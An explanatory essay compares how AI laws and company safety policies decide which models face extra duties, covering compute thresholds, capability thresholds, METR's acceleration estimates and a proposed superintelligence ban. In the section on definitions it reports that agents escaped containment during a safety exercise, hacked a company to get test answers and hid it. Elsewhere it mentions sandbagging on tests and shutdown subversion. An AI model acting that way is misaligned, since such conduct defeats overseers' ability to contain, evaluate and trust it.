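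The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a model falls into that category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that a developer can contest the classification by using evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk.

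The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Applying this definition requires deciding which models are the most advanced, which is hard when one leads at puzzles and another at office work. Because of the compute presumption, officials usually don't have to decide this. The European Commission's *Recital 111* justifies the scheme on the grounds that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities".

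When the Commission designates a model itself, it must consider a list of criteria. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) begins with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute. Training cost, time or energy use can substitute for the compute figure. Later criteria include benchmark results and how many businesses and people use the model. Much of the list therefore measures size or reach, and no item is specific to hacking or weapons.

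Developers of models in this category have to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated that October, still describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

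California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

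Both laws apply to Atlas, but neither applies to Picklock. Using more computing power to train Picklock wouldn't necessarily bring it under either law, because both cover only models built for a wide range of tasks. A developer could spend 10^27 operations on a system that only broke into networks and still argue that it wasn't general-purpose. That argument would be weaker if the developer had started with an ordinary language model and trained it further on hacking.

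Compute thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations in about two years and one month, and soon afterwards with few enough to fall below the European threshold. Meanwhile, bigger budgets and cheaper chips push a growing number of ordinary models over that threshold.

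Both laws use compute to determine which developers must look for dangerous abilities, but not which abilities are dangerous. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its results, including a model helping with biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The EU's code of practice for these models lists four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.

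### Thresholds for each dangerous ability

The leading companies' safety policies set thresholds for particular abilities instead of using the proxy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, gives the most detailed account of such thresholds in current use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) work similarly but cover different abilities.

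| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people | No | No | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and skill at deception that they could plausibly sabotage important work.

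Even "can develop a new weapon" combines several abilities, so it needs a rule for combining them. A model meets Anthropic's threshold only if it can get a team through the whole process, from designing the agent and testing it to formulating and spreading it. A model that excelled at design but couldn't help with the later steps would not qualify. In effect, the policy scores a model by its weakest step. That is easier to defend here than in a general intelligence test, because a weapon that nobody can spread poses little threat.

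Separate thresholds let a company treat one model differently in different domains. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 had crossed the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one, and that its risk in automated AI research was low. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

Atlas crosses none of these thresholds. Picklock would cross OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic's policy doesn't set one. Anthropic might still take precautions with Picklock, as it did when it gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos. But when a policy doesn't list an ability, the company has to decide on precautions at the time. These policies also bind only the companies that adopt them, and Picklock's developer may not have one.

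Thresholds with words like "significantly help" leave much to the judgement of the company being assessed. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

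### When AI research speeds up

A threshold for automated AI research has proved especially hard to write. Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The simpler one requires models that can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), which nobody claims has happened.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

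- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

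Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, their product grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold in a year. Researchers who get twice as much done won't necessarily double the rate, because a shortage of computing or ideas may limit them.

The policy measures this progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". So a threshold for one dangerous ability, doing AI research, relies on a single number for everything a company's models can do. That number must also be close enough to an interval scale for "twice as fast" to mean something.

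METR tried to find out whether the doubling had happened. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks taking an unusually close look at the company's internal data, including benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the past year's progress on benchmarks equalled that of the previous two years.

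The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The policy's threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so the index can't show whether Anthropic's rate was above or below it.

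Other choices move the estimate further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR says the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR also guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which matters because the policy compares progress with what would have happened without AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace was 2, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The threshold is double that, or 2.4, so by this estimate Anthropic had not reached it. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were as high as 3. The pace without AI would then have been 1.4 and the threshold 2.8, so Anthropic would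 have passed it.

Well-informed people disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private version, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the later assessment and thought it had been.

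On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card was about one model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

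Letting expectations count is sensible because benchmarks show a faster trend only after the research that caused it is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. A company that waited for proof would start its precautions late. But nobody outside the company can check an expectation. Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

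Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop or slow development. The policy calls for the company to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment, and write risk reports for outsiders to review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to these alone. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

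### Definitions of superintelligence and AGI

Some rules depend on the idea of AI that matches or surpasses people. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw such systems. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as artificial superintelligence if it shows, or could show with easy modification, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

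The first part requires much less than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Bostrom's superintelligence has to far exceed people in nearly every domain, but under the bill's summary a system only has to match them across a "broad range". The summary doesn't specify whether the people are average adults or leading experts, or how many domains make a broad range. Atlas would very likely qualify, and so would the best chatbots of 2026 if the standard is an average adult and the domains are mostly written work.

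A November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason* argues in its headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". According to the article, the ban also covers systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". That wording could cover a model with modest general ability that has learned to keep itself running.

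The vagueness matters more here than it would in a law that only required paperwork, because this one would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with what its sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The claim that Atlas matches human performance across a broad range of domains is true under some reasonable ways of choosing the people and counting the domains, and false under others. A criminal court should convict only if the claim is true under all of them, so prosecutors might be able to use the ban only against a system far beyond Atlas. Developers would still have to guess in advance where the line was.

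The second part of the definition avoids these problems because it describes a harm, which can be done without taking a view about intelligence. But it is hard to prove that a system meets it, since nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A regulator would have to infer that from narrower abilities such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. It is also unclear whether Picklock would qualify, because it could damage government networks, which might count as "undermining" the government, but couldn't plan what to do next.

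Elsewhere, the summary addresses Picklock more directly. The proposal would create a federal agency to monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised cyberattacks. The case the sponsors cited also involved specific abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. Preventing a repeat requires measuring hacking and deception, whether or not the agents were smarter than people. *Reason* reports that by November Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is closer to a domain trigger.

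Companies have written similar concepts into contracts. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Under OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. The board could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, even though neither company could measure it.

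The two companies tried different ways to fix this. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors. Profit has a true zero and auditors can check it, but it measures the success of a business rather than the capability of a system. Picklock might earn $100 billion from the world's intelligence agencies, while a far more capable system given away free would earn none. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, so that less money depended on the panel's verdict.

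A panel settles who picks the weights, though it doesn't supply the missing measure. Courts and examiners have long worked this way. Two businesses can agree in advance to accept a panel's decision even if they would disagree with its reasons, but someone who could go to prison needs to know beforehand what the law forbids.

A US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Used this way, the term is too broad to act as a legal trigger, because it covers Atlas, Picklock and even spam filters. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new name alone brings no additional systems under any law. But it could confuse readers who see the same words in an agency's press release and in the Sanders bill.

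### Choosing a trigger

Here is how the main rules treat the two invented models.

| Trigger | Atlas | Picklock |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption (10^25 operations) | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| SB 53 (10^26 operations) | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's hacking thresholds | Don't apply | Apply, if its developer has such a policy |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Don't apply | Don't apply |
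| Ban Act, human-level performance | Probably applies | Doesn't apply |
| Ban Act, ability to disempower humanity | Doesn't apply | Unclear |

The table makes compute look like a worse trigger than it is, because the two invented models, Atlas and Picklock, are unusual. Models' abilities usually rise together, so a system as able as Atlas would normally be a good hacker too, unless its developer had worked to prevent it. Most dangerous models so far have also been large general ones. A compute trigger could therefore be right about nearly all real models, even though it is wrong about Atlas and Picklock.

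Compute has other advantages. Developers can estimate it before training, so a regulator can ask for precautions before a dangerous model exists. It doesn't depend on tests, so developers can't avoid the rule by picking easy ones or by training a model to do badly on them. A compute threshold also covers abilities that nobody has thought to list. If a large model turned out to be dangerously good at, say, manipulating financial markets, its developer would already have a duty to assess and report risks.

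Developers can get round a rule based on training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by using less compute in training and more when the model is in use. A regulator therefore can't treat a low figure as a sign of safety, or of bad faith, since an honest company may use both methods just to save money.

One reason to prefer domain triggers for any measure that is expensive or hard to reverse is that they are closer to the harm. They also don't apply to Atlas, and they show which precaution to take. If a model can help make a pathogen, it needs filters on biology questions. If it can find software flaws, the people who repair them need a head start.

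The companies' capability thresholds have almost the opposite weaknesses to compute thresholds. Somebody has to foresee each danger before setting a threshold for it, and only one of the three companies has one for manipulation, although AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters. Testing mostly happens after the model has been built. Success on a test proves that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Companies also usually test their own models.

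A crude threshold does less harm when crossing it has mild consequences. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 400 models are above a compute threshold, including 40 of the dangerous ones. A law that banned every model above the threshold would ban 360 harmless models. If the law instead required those 400 models to take a test that was right 90% of the time, the test would flag 36 of the 40 dangerous models and 36 of the 360 harmless ones. The law could then restrict 72 models instead of 400.

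Four dangerous models would pass the tests by mistake, and ten, including Picklock, would never be tested because they were below the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include Picklock would also bring in hundreds of harmless small models. A better remedy is to let a regulator order tests of a model of any size when there is evidence of a particular danger, such as an incident report, an employee's warning, or an advertisement for breaking into networks. The Commission's power to designate models under the AI Act goes partway toward this, but it covers only general-purpose models.
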